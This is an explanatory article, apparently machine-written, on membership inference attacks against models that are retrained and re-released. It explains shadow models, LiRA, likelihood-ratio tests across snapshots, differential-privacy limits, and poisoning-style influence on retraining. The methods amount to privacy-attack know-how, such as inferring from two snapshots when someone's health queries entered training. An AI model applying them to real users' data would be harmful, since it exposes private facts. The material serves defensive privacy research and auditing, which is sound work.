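# Whether alternating training and probing lets an adversary infer which samples a model learned

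## How a model that keeps learning exposes itself to comparison

Membership inference means trying to determine, from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour, whether a given sample was in its training data. A sample can be a photograph, a medical record, an email or a passage of text. Membership matters when it is itself revealing. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned that person's diagnosis. Most research on the problem is about models that are trained once and not updated.

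Operators usually keep training a model after releasing it. They collect new data, sometimes including users' queries, train the model again and release the next version. A snapshot is a version that stays fixed between two rounds of training, and the update set is the samples that turn one snapshot into the next. If an outsider sends the same input to the snapshots before and after an update, the difference between the two answers contains some information about the update set. A probe is an input sent to observe the answer rather than to get work done.

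*Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and Deng, 2026) describes the general form of the cycle, in which each update can insert samples, remove samples, or both, and a sample may be inserted and removed several times. A sample counts as a member of a snapshot if the latest update that touched it was an insertion, or if it was in the original training set and no update has touched it since. The attacker need not have been watching when the update happened, because some providers keep old versions open to queries. OpenAI, for example, gives its snapshots dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Fu and colleagues also describe a user who falls ill and asks a service many health questions. The operator trains on the questions, and the user has them removed after recovering. Someone who can tell when those samples were inserted and removed can tell when the user was ill.

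The operator can make the next snapshot in two main ways. Fine-tuning starts from the current snapshot's parameters and trains further on the update set alone. Full retraining starts afresh on all the data collected so far. Fu and colleagues model each snapshot as a function of the previous snapshot and the update set, while *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) assumes that the operator processes the whole accumulated dataset at every step. The choice should matter to an attacker. After fine-tuning, the update set is the only data that has changed the parameters since the previous snapshot, so a change in the model's answers can be attributed to it fairly directly. After full retraining, the new samples are only a fraction of the training data, and a different random start slightly changes the answers on every sample, new or old.

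### Loss, confidence and the gap between them

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each possible label. Its confidence on a sample is the probability it gives to the correct label, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.01 at 99% confidence, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. A language model does much the same for each word in a text, where the correct label is the word that actually comes next.

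Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to lower the loss on the training samples. The loss on a fresh sample falls only to the extent that the sample resembles them. The generalization error is the average loss on fresh samples minus the average loss on training samples, and a model overfits when this error is large.

Accuracy can hide the gap almost completely. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. It labelled 99.94% of its training images correctly and 93.63% of its test images, which looks harmless. The average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on test images, a ratio of 71. (As confidences, those two losses are 99.7% and about 80%.)

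Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, built a malicious training algorithm whose models barely overfit but still reveal exact membership to anyone who knows how to query them. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore reassuring if the operator is honest, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

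### The game and the threshold test

Researchers measure an attack with a game, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines as follows. A challenger draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a sample from the training set or draw a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the sample with its correct label, may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must say whether the sample was drawn from the training set.

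The fresh sample has to come from the same population. Otherwise the attacker could win without the model, say by noticing that all the members are older than all the non-members. This mistake is easy to make with data that arrives over time.

The simplest attack, due to Yeom and colleagues, computes the loss on the sample and labels the sample a member if the loss falls below a threshold. Nearly every later attack also compares a number, called the attack's score, to a threshold, but uses a better score than the raw loss. The attacker's choice of threshold determines the true-positive rate, which is the share of members correctly flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members wrongly flagged. A more lenient threshold raises both rates.

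Accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the samples are members, can be a misleading measure of how well a test identifies members. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 25,000 images, held back another 25,000, and ran the loss test, which was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the strongest candidates for membership, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. The test could still recognise non-members, since the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

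They also compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else. The other is right about each user with probability 50.05%. Both have the same accuracy, but the first seriously harms the users it identifies, while the second is useless. Researchers therefore now usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

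Even that figure has to be read alongside the base rate, the share of candidates who are members. If an attack flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members, 99% of its flags are correct when half of the candidates are members, but only about half are correct when one in a hundred is. An attacker with a long list of names and no prior reason to suspect any of them faces a base rate closer to one in a hundred, or lower.

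### Shadow models and the attack to beat

The raw loss doesn't reliably show whether the model trained on a sample, because samples differ in difficulty. A clear picture of a ship gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a blurry one may get a high loss even if it did. The attacker needs to know what loss to expect on that sample if the model trained on it and if it didn't.

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains models similar to the target on data the attacker holds, and so knows which samples were in each model's training set. The attacker then records how each model responds to samples inside and outside that set. In the original version, the attacker uses these records to train a separate model that predicts whether a sample was in the target's training set.

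The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues, uses shadow models to test one sample at a time. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the sample and half without, and records each model's confidence p on it. The attacker converts each p to log(p/(1−p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to the "in" models and one to the "out" models. The attacker then observes the target's confidence on the sample once and converts it the same way. The score is the probability density of this value under the "in" curve divided by its density under the "out" curve. A variant that takes less computation trains only "out" models, in advance, and tests whether the target's confidence is unusually high for a non-member.

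With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in a hundred classes) and 1.4% on Wikipedia text. The plain loss test identified 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1%. Attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%, so accuracy alone hides most of the improvement. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that newer attacks are still measured against LiRA.

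The cascading attack in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a good current baseline for a single snapshot. LiRA judges every sample separately, which wastes information. If two images are nearly identical, a low loss on one may only mean that the model trained on the other, so knowing whether one was in the training set helps to classify the other. The cascading attack runs LiRA once and picks out the samples it classifies with the most confidence. It then trains new shadow models that all include the presumed members and leave out the presumed non-members, and tests the remaining samples again, for up to ten rounds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the true-positive rate from 8.45% to 9.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.62% to 45.37% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the attack took about 35 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with about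 six hours for LiRA.

These attackers start with a lot of information. In the cascading experiments, the attacker has the full pool of images from which the operator drew the training set, and knows that half the pool was used. When Du and colleagues did not let the attacker train shadow models on the samples being tested, their best method caught 3.29% on CIFAR-10 and 11.5% on CIFAR-100.

The attack's success depends at least as much on how the target model was trained. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA against their CIFAR-10 network and identified 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With stronger measures against overfitting, the figure fell to 2.7%. When they fine-tuned a network already trained on a large general image collection, it fell to 0.5%, and that model was also the most accurate of the three. Precision fell too. With the stronger measures but no fine-tuning, about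 67% of the samples LiRA flagged were members on average, though this varied widely between target models. That figure is for a much stricter threshold, set from shadow models, and a pool where one candidate in a hundred was a member. They didn't run the cascading attack, so how much of the drop it would reverse is unknown.

With one snapshot, a well-equipped attacker can confidently identify a minority of members if the model overfits, and very few if the operator has trained it carefully. Any advantage from a second snapshot has to be measured against this baseline.

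### The limit that differential privacy sets

All of the figures so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise them. Differential privacy gives a ceiling that holds for every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. It is a property of the training process, which must involve some randomness. Call the process M, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

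Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Neural networks are usually given this guarantee by training them with DP-SGD, a form of gradient training that clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise.

The limit on an attacker follows almost at once. Let D contain the sample in question and D′ have some other record in its place, and let S be all the outputs on which the attacker would answer "member". Then the left-hand probability is the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

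true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

The same argument for the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε · (1 − true-positive rate) + δ.

An attacker can't make both kinds of error rare unless ε is large. Suppose the attacker tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignore δ. At ε = 1, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members. The limit rises to 5.5% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee gives almost no protection. A model may still resist every known attack at ε = 8, but not because of the guarantee. Yeom and colleagues gave an earlier, cruder limit, under which the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is at most e^ε − 1. It rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.69.

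When a model is released several times, M must represent the whole training history, and its output must be all the snapshots together. Michel and colleagues state their version of the two inequalities this way, for an attacker who sees the entire sequence. An ε calculated only for the last round of training doesn't cover that attacker.

### Attackers who train and attackers who probe

Attackers in the membership game only observe, but earlier work on machine learning security also considered attackers who influence training. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considered spam filters and network intrusion detection systems, and divided attacks by the attacker's influence. A causative attack alters training through some control over the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for information by other means, such as probing.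 The paper dealt mostly with attackers who want to slip past a filter or make it useless, but noted that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential facts about its training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) made privacy a separate category and allowed for both kinds of attack on it. An attacker may probe a released model for information about its training data, or may contribute training samples in the hope of making the model reveal something about other people's samples. Contributing samples for such a purpose is commonly called poisoning.

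When an operator retrains a model periodically, an attacker can alternate between contributing training data and probing the model, using what they see in one snapshot to decide what to submit for the next. If the operator trains the model only once, the attacker can contribute only before release and probe only afterward, so the probing can't guide further contributions.

Barreno and colleagues analysed a simplified detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its past data, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point far outside that radius. Each round, the attacker places points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target, and retraining moves the centre towards it. By their formula, moving the centre by three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds, about ten over ten rounds, and never fewer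 than eight, however many rounds there are. In this example, the attacker supplies all the data and always knows where the edge is. A real attacker would have to probe the detector after every retraining to find the edge again.

Huang and colleagues describe a more realistic test, in which an operator retrained a detector of abnormal network traffic every week. The attacker added junk traffic and increased it by a few per cent each week. Within weeks the detector was missing far more attacks, even though before each retraining the operator removed every anomaly the detector had caught.

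Both of these attackers wanted to get past a detector, but an attacker after private data can use the same loop, and some services make this very easy. If an operator trains on user queries, as in the health example, a probe may end up in the next update set, whether or not the attacker meant it to. In principle, differential privacy protects well against this. Huang and colleagues point out that with a small enough ε, the last record stays protected even from an attacker who has chosen every other record in the dataset.

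### Three questions to keep apart

"Which samples did the model learn?" can mean three things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

In the membership game, the attacker tries to determine whether a model learned someone else's sample. The attacker has the candidate sample but played no part in submitting it, and may have no particular reason to think the model was trained on it. One snapshot of the model can be enough to try, with the success rates given above.

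To infer when a model learned a sample, an attacker needs answers from several snapshots of the model and can make new kinds of errors. The attacker can correctly infer that the sample was in the training data at some point but get its entry date wrong, or miss that the operator later removed it.

Whether the model learned the attacker's own submissions should be by far the easiest of the three questions to answer. The attacker wrote the sample, knows exactly when it was submitted, and can make it as strange as necessary to leave a visible trace. Auditors deliberately work this way. In the tests by Michel and colleagues, the auditor picks an unusual sample, known as a canary, and chooses the round in which to insert it. A positive answer would show that the operator trained on that submission, but would not yet reveal anything about anyone else's data.

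## Why two versions reveal more than one

The effect appears even when a learner publishes only an average. Suppose an operator has 1,000 records, each a single number, and publishes their average, 50.0. The operator then adds ten records and publishes the new average, 50.1. The total has risen from 1,000 × 50.0 = 50,000 to 1,010 × 50.1 = 50,601, so the ten new records add up to 601 and average 60.1. Anyone who knows both averages and the record counts can calculate that figure, even though the operator never published it.

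Both averages here are exact, which matters because the subtraction multiplies any error in the second average by 101. If the operator had rounded both to one decimal place, the ten new records could average anything from about 50 to about 70.

### How far one record moves an average

Suppose an attacker suspects that one of the ten new records has the value 150, and knows that records in the population average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A record of 150 raises the batch's expected average by 10. The average of ten ordinary records also varies by chance, with a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6.3, so the suspected record shifts the batch average by about 1.6 standard errors. In the pool of 1,010 records, it shifts the average by only 0.1. The standard error there is about 0.63, so the shift is about 0.16 standard errors, a tenth of what it is in the batch.

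In general, a record that lies k standard deviations from the mean shifts an average of n records by k/√n standard errors. For records with several features, k is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the mean in standard deviations and allows for features that vary together. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, show that this shift determines how well the best possible attack on a single published average can do:

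true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + k/√n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The result is a limit, for datasets in which the numbers of records and features grow in proportion. It doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but the features must be independent and extreme values can't be too common.

An ordinary record can be detected if it has many features. With d independent features, its squared distance is about d, because small deviations on every feature add up. Azize and Basu tested the formula on averages of 1,000 records with 5,000 yes-or-no features each, and it closely predicted the attack's success. For an ordinary record in that dataset, the formula gives a true-positive rate of about 46% at a false-positive rate of 1%, using one average and no updates.

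A single average exposes ordinary records when the features far outnumber the records. With two averages, the features only have to outnumber the records in the update. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, prove a version of this for independent features that follow bell curves. Suppose there are 100,000 records with 1,000 features each, and the last ten records arrive in an update. By their bounds, no attack on the last average alone can be right about a typical record more than about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attack that uses both averages is right at least 88% of the time. In their simulation with 200 initial records, 250 features and updates of many sizes, the attack with both averages never did worse than the attack with only the last one, even when the update was much larger than the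 original dataset.

### The game with many releases

Michel and colleagues extend the argument from two releases to any number. In each of the T rounds of their sequential game, a batch of n fresh records arrives, and the operator publishes the average of all the records so far. Before the first round, a coin flip decides whether a particular record, the target, goes into the data. If it does, it replaces a randomly chosen record in the batch of one round, τ, so the batch stays the same size. The attacker sees all T averages and knows both the target and τ, but can't influence the data, and must say whether the target was included.

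The attacker's best test for whether the target was included is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything the attacker observed if the target was included, divided by the probability of the same observations if it wasn't. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate. LiRA has to estimate such a ratio from shadow models, but for averages of normally distributed data the attacker can calculate it exactly.

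Let k be the target's distance from the population mean and u the distance of the batch average in round τ, both in standard deviations and both counted as positive if above the mean. For records with one feature, Michel and colleagues obtain a formula that simplifies to

log LR = ½ log(n/(n−1)) + (n/(n−1)) · (ku − u²/2) − k²/(2(n−1)).

In the example, n is 10 and k is 5. The ten new records average 60.1, so u is 0.505 and the ratio is about 3.8. An attacker who started with even odds that the record was in the batch should now put the probability at 79%. If the ten records had averaged exactly 50, the ratio would have been 0.26, which is evidence that the record was not in the batch.

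An attacker who saw only the last average would use the same formula with n = 1,010 and u = 0.005. The ratio is then 1.01, so the probability stays close to 50%.

At a base rate of one in a hundred, even a ratio of 3.8 raises the probability only from 1% to just under 4%.

### Why the other transitions drop out

The formula uses only one batch average, although the attacker saw T releases. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property.

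The probability of a whole sequence of releases is a product. It has one factor for each release, namely the probability of that release given all the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore also a product, with one factor per release:

LR = ∏ₜ p(release t | earlier releases, target in round τ) / p(release t | earlier releases, no target).

Before round τ, the target isn't in the data under either hypothesis, so the numerator and denominator of each factor are equal and the factor is 1.

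Each factor after round τ is also 1, though this is less obvious. If the operator added the target, it stays in the dataset and affects every later average. But the attacker already has the previous average, which includes that effect. To get the next average, the operator only adds a new batch, which doesn't contain the target under either hypothesis. Given the previous average, the next one is therefore equally probable under both.

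Suppose the operator in the example adds another ten records and publishes a third average, 50.2. The new total is 1,020 × 50.2 = 51,204, so the latest ten records add up to 603 and average 60.3. The third average adds no information about the ten records added before them.

Only the factor for round τ is left, and it depends on the averages just before and just after the target went in. An attacker who knows τ can ignore all the other releases without losing any information.

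This also limits what an attacker can learn about old data. A record from the original 1,000 is first used to train the first release, along with 999 others. Later releases don't make that record easier to find unless the operator removes it. Watching updates helps the attacker find records that arrive in small batches.

Isolation also makes the test robust to some changes in the data. Michel and colleagues show that the population can drift from round to round without affecting the test, as long as the attacker knows the mean and spread in round τ. An attacker who gets those wrong can reach the opposite conclusion. If the population mean had risen to 60 by the time the ten records arrived, a batch average of 60.1 would be expected without the suspected record, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.8 to about 0.35.

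### Ten releases or a hundred

An attacker who knows τ and has the releases on either side of it gets evidence from a batch of n records. The attack's error rates depend only on the batch size and on how unusual the target is, so it doesn't matter how late round τ occurs or how many releases follow.

An attacker who has only the last release sees the average over all nT records. The same error formulas apply with nT in place of n, so the target's shift shrinks from k/√n to k/√(nT) standard errors. After 100 rounds, the shift is a tenth of what it was in the target's own batch, and it keeps shrinking as data accumulates.

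Michel and colleagues simulated ten releases with batches of ten, and in round five they inserted a target five standard deviations from the mean. Over 50,000 runs, the likelihood ratio from the full sequence separated the two cases sharply at the fifth release and stayed roughly level afterwards. With only the latest release, the separation peaked at around the fifth and then declined. They drew all the batches from the same 20 base records, so the batches overlapped and broke the theory's assumption of independence, but a repeat with separate batches gave the same pattern. In another simulation, they held the target's distance at three and raised the number of features from two to 50, and the attack's success didn't change.

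This assumes that the attacker knows when the target would have entered. That is realistic for an auditor, who chooses the round, and sometimes for an outsider, who may know when a person subscribed to a service. An attacker who doesn't know can compute the likelihood ratio for every round and take the largest, but each extra round adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% over ten rounds, the attacker needs a threshold that an ordinary batch passes only about 0.1% of the time.

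If every round is equally likely, the best test averages the ratios instead of taking the largest. In the simulations, both tests lost power as releases accumulated, but both remained more powerful than the attack on the last release. Their advantage was larger for more unusual targets.

The error formulas that Michel and colleagues derive show how much depends on knowing the round. With batches of ten and a false-positive rate of 1%, they give these true-positive rates:

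| What the attacker has | Target at 5 standard deviations, 10 releases | Same target, 100 releases | Target at 10 standard deviations, 10 releases | Same target, 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, and the round of entry | 22% | 22% | 81% | 81% |
| All releases, but not the round (largest ratio) | 6.4% | 2.2% | 54% | 29% |
| Only the last release | 3.3% | 1.5% | 9.1% | 2.2% |

For the target at five standard deviations, an attacker who has 100 releases but doesn't know the date does hardly better than one who has only the last release, and neither does much better than chance. For the more extreme target, having the full sequence still helps a lot without the date. Knowing roughly when a person was ill should also help, because the attacker then has only a few rounds to search and can use a less strict threshold.

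It is also easier to detect that the target is present than to identify which round included it. With ten releases and the target at five standard deviations, the round with the largest ratio is the true round only about 54% of the time. In the other cases, one of the nine batches without the target has a larger ratio by chance.

### When the evidence doesn't stay in one place

One step of gradient training on a neural network is close to taking an average. For each sample in a batch, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that sample. It then averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters. An attacker who knows the step size and can see the parameters before and after the step can recover the average gradient. Michel and colleagues show that isolation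 then holds as before, with the target's gradient in place of its value. They use this result to audit models trained with DP-SGD.

So for a network, what matters is how unusual a sample's gradient is. In linear regression, once the model has reached its best fit, the squared distance is how badly the model predicts the sample's label multiplied by how unusual the sample's features are. A sample with unusual features but a perfectly predicted label has no gradient at the best fit, so it leaves no trace.

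An attacker can isolate the target sample's effect only if the sample enters training between exactly one pair of consecutive snapshots. Each snapshot must also depend on the past only through the snapshot just before it, and the attacker must have seen that previous snapshot. These conditions can fail in several ways.

The operator may use the sample again. Michel and colleagues show that if copies of the target go into several batches and the attacker knows which ones, the logarithms of the separate ratios add up. The evidence is spread over more rounds, but the total is larger. A target at five standard deviations that went into all ten batches would produce ten shifts of 1.6 standard errors, which combine to about five standard errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker would catch nearly every case. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule would find it harder to add up the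 right rounds.

Networks that train on old data at every update are harder to analyse than averages. When an operator recomputes an average, the old records cancel exactly in the subtraction, but in a network they don't, because old samples produce new gradients each time they are used in training. Jagielski and colleagues point out that if every update trains on the whole accumulated dataset, a sample's loss should fall at each update, not only at the one that adds it.

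The attacker may not have the preceding snapshot. In the averaging example, an attacker who misses one release can only recover the average of 20 records by subtraction, instead of the average of 10. For a target at five standard deviations, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% falls from 22% to 11%, and it falls further with each release the attacker misses. Fu and colleagues note that the attacker can't recover either event if the operator adds a sample and removes it again between two snapshots that the attacker queries.

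Many training algorithms also use momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients rather than just the current one. If each step keeps 90% of the previous average, a sample's gradient still contributes at 90% strength one step later and 81% two steps later, even if the operator never uses the sample again. Two neighbouring snapshots are then not enough to reconstruct the latest batch's contribution. A similar problem arises when the operator takes many steps between releases, as operators usually do, because the attacker sees only the combined effect of those steps.

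Michel and colleagues also assume that the records follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread. Their exact formula and error rates require this assumption, but the cancellation works for any distribution, provided that the batches are independent and the attacker knows the distribution.

Knowing the distribution matters more. If the attacker has to estimate the population mean, the other releases become useful again because they show what ordinary batches look like. The attack also loses some power, because errors in the estimate carry over into the ratio. For networks, the corresponding assumption is that the average gradient of a batch follows a bell curve, which is plausible for large batches. Michel and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with and without DP-SGD, and found a clear departure in only one of the six cases. But the gradients have about ten thousand dimensions,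 so they could test the assumption only along a few directions.

Most outsiders can't see the model's parameters, so they have to compare its scores on the sample before and after an update, for instance by taking the difference or the ratio. Those scores also change for other reasons. Fu and colleagues followed one training sample through 80 snapshots of a small language model, changing 1% of the training data at each update. They removed the sample at snapshot 36 and put it back at snapshot 70. In between, the model's confidence on the sample kept fluctuating, sometimes by more than it changed when the sample was removed or put back. An attack that looked for the largest change between neighbouring snapshots dated the return to snapshot 40, thirty updates too early.

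## What one update reveals about the samples in it

In 2022, Jagielski and colleagues designed the standard attacks for an adversary who has a candidate sample and sees only the model's outputs before and after an update. Michel and colleagues still used these attacks as baselines in 2026, as did Fu and colleagues.

### Scoring a sample on both snapshots

The attacker computes the sample's score on each snapshot, then combines the two scores by taking their difference or ratio. The score can be the loss or a more refined measure, such as LiRA's likelihood ratio. With losses, the score difference measures how far the loss fell during the update, and the score ratio divides the later loss by the earlier one to give the fraction that remains. Adding a small constant to both losses keeps the ratio stable when the earlier loss is close to zero. A large fall, or a small remaining fraction, suggests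 that the sample was in the update set.

The two formulas can rank samples differently. If sample A's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and sample B's from 0.2 to 0.05, A has the larger fall, but B has the smaller fraction of its loss left (25%, compared with 75% for A).

The attacker also needs a threshold, and how to set it depends on what other data they have. An attacker with a large pool of candidates, half of them from the update set, can flag the half whose loss fell most, or only the top tenth to be surer of each one. Few real attackers would have such a pool. A more realistic attacker trains a shadow model, updates it on a random half of some samples they hold, and uses the threshold that works best there on the real model. An attacker who has only samples from outside the update set can pick a threshold that, say, one in ten of them would pass.

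One shadow model is enough here because the attacker only has to estimate a single number. Jagielski and colleagues compared their formulas with an attack that Min Chen and colleagues had built to detect deletions, which trains a classifier to combine the two snapshots' outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes, the classifier with up to 30 shadow models still did worse than the formulas with one, though sometimes not by much.

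### A fixed factor or a fixed amount

Jagielski and colleagues justify both formulas with models simple enough to work out exactly. Let the model be a single point f, and let its loss on a sample x be the squared distance ‖f − x‖². (The point that minimises this loss over a dataset is the average.) The gradient of the loss is 2(f − x), so one gradient step on x with step size η moves the model from f₀ to

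f₁ = f₀ − 2η(f₀ − x).

Subtracting x from both sides gives f₁ − x = (1 − 2η)(f₀ − x). The update multiplies the distance to the sample by 1 − 2η, and therefore the loss by (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, 64% of the loss remains, wherever the sample was. A loss of 100 falls by 36, to 64, while a loss of 4 falls by only 1.44, to 2.56.

Now let the loss be the plain distance ‖f − x‖, which a kind of median minimises. Its gradient always has length one, however far away the sample is, so the step is

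f₁ = f₀ − η(f₀ − x)/‖f₀ − x‖.

The model moves η towards the sample, and the loss falls by exactly η unless η is larger than the original distance, in which case the step overshoots. With η = 0.1, a loss of 10 becomes 9.9 and a loss of 2 becomes 1.9. Here the difference between the old and new loss is the same for every sample, but their ratio varies.

In either case, a sample from outside the update would show exactly this change only by coincidence. If the update is one step on one sample and the attacker knows η, the right formula is a perfect test. Real updates take many steps on many samples, and a neural network's loss follows neither example. Consistent with this, Jagielski and colleagues found that the ratio usually did better after a single small update, but the difference sometimes matched or beat it after a large one. Over several updates, the better formula depended on the dataset.

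### When the attacker sees only right or wrong

Some services return a label without a probability, so the attacker learns only whether each snapshot classifies the sample correctly. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, in this case, the best attack that uses both snapshots is no more accurate than the best attack that uses only the later one.

The proof assumes that the earlier snapshot is equally accurate on members of the update set and on fresh samples, which is reasonable because it trained on neither. The proof also assumes that the later snapshot is more accurate on members than on fresh samples, both among samples the earlier snapshot got right and among those it got wrong.

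An invented example shows how the proof works. Take 100 members and 100 non-members, and let the earlier snapshot get 80 of each right:

| Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 79 | 76 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 16 |

The attacker is right most often by answering "member" wherever members outnumber non-members. These are exactly the two rows where the later snapshot is right, so the earlier snapshot's answer never changes the decision. The assumptions guarantee that members are ahead in those two rows. Because each earlier answer has equal totals of members and non-members, non-members must be ahead in the other two.

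The theorem is only about accuracy, though. In the example, an attacker could flag only the 14 samples that went from wrong to right, and 10 of those flags, or 71%, would be correct. If the attacker instead flagged every sample the later snapshot gets right, only 53% of the flags would be correct. So the earlier snapshot can still help an attacker who wants to be more confident about a few people.

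### Accuracy and the size of the update

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on four small models. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and a single-layer network on 25,000 shoppers' purchase histories from the Purchase100 dataset. They also fine-tuned two models already trained on large general collections, an image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and the language model BERT on 25,000 film reviews.

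On Fashion-MNIST, with ten samples in the update, the best attack using model snapshots from before and after the update was right 79% of the time. The best attack without the earlier snapshot was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 320 samples in the update, the attack with both snapshots was still right 70% of the time.

Those figures are for the best combination of score and formula. With the plain loss as the score, which takes much less work, the best accuracies at the smallest update size were:

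| Dataset and update size | New data only: later snapshot | New data only: both snapshots | All data: later snapshot | All data: both snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 53% | 72% | 52% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 53% | 68% | 59% | 63% |
| Purchase100, 250 | 51% | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Film reviews, 10 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 58% |

The CIFAR-10 row covers a fine-tuned pretrained network, the approach that gave Jebreel and Sánchez their lowest rate of identified members with one snapshot. Here too, the later snapshot alone barely helped the attacker after an update on new data. Adding the earlier snapshot raised accuracy by 15 points, so a model that resists single-snapshot attacks can still reveal which samples it learned from when it is updated.

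The attacks look stronger when the attacker flags only the candidates most likely to be members. After a CIFAR-10 update on 250 new samples, 92% of the flagged candidates were members, and these made up 18% of all members. Half the candidates were members, so the false-positive rate was about 1.6%. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 10% of the flags would have been correct. That is about ten times the base rate, but too low to establish that any particular flagged sample was a member.

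Larger updates weaken the attack, more on some datasets than others. When Jagielski and colleagues updated models on 2,000 new samples, 8% of the original training set, the share of correct flags fell from 92% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 90% to 71% on Fashion-MNIST. On Purchase100 it fell from 70% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These 2022 results come from models that were small even then; the Fashion-MNIST classifier has 7,850 parameters. The experiments show that the effect occurs in real training, but we can infer little from their percentages about a current large language model. The percentages also aren't upper limits for small models. In tests on Fashion-MNIST without added noise, Michel and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio test on the parameters identified members better than the loss difference or ratio did, even though all three compared the same two snapshots.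 The likelihood-ratio test used the whole change in the parameters, which contains much more information than two losses.

### Training on the new data or on all of it

The table has separate columns for updates on only the new data and updates on all the data collected so far. In these experiments, both kinds of update start from the current snapshot, so neither is retraining from scratch.

Jagielski and colleagues work out the difference exactly for a model that is an average. If the model already fits the old data as well as possible, the gradients of the old samples add up to zero. A step on all the data is then the same as a step on the new data alone, with the step size multiplied by the share of samples that are new. With 250 new samples and 25,000 old ones, the step is about 1% as long as a step on the new data alone.

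A shorter step doesn't hide anything from an attacker who sees exact outputs. The paper proves that the score difference works on average after either kind of update, if there are enough features. In a neural network, the old samples' gradients don't cancel, and the changes they cause can obscure a small effect from the new samples.

Operators who train on all the data can compensate by taking larger steps, and Jagielski and colleagues did so with a learning rate ten times higher. For small updates, all-data training usually exposed the new samples less than training on the new data alone. As the update grew from 250 to 8,000 samples on CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell by about ten points against new-data training but only about two against all-data training, so all-data training exposed the samples more at the largest size. On Purchase100, their best attack was more accurate against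 all-data training even at the smallest size.

Their rule of thumb is to train on all the data when the update is small and on only the new data when it is large. They attribute the reversal to the higher learning rate, but they didn't vary the learning rate separately from the choice of data. The rule might not hold with different settings, and an operator would have to run the attacks to find out.

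### Several updates in a row

An attacker with a series of snapshots may want to know whether a sample was in any of the updates, or which one it was in. Jagielski and colleagues built an attack for each purpose. The Back-Front attack compares only the first and last snapshots, treating the whole series as one large update. The Delta attack compares each pair of neighbouring snapshots and assigns the sample to an update if the sample's loss changed enough between them.

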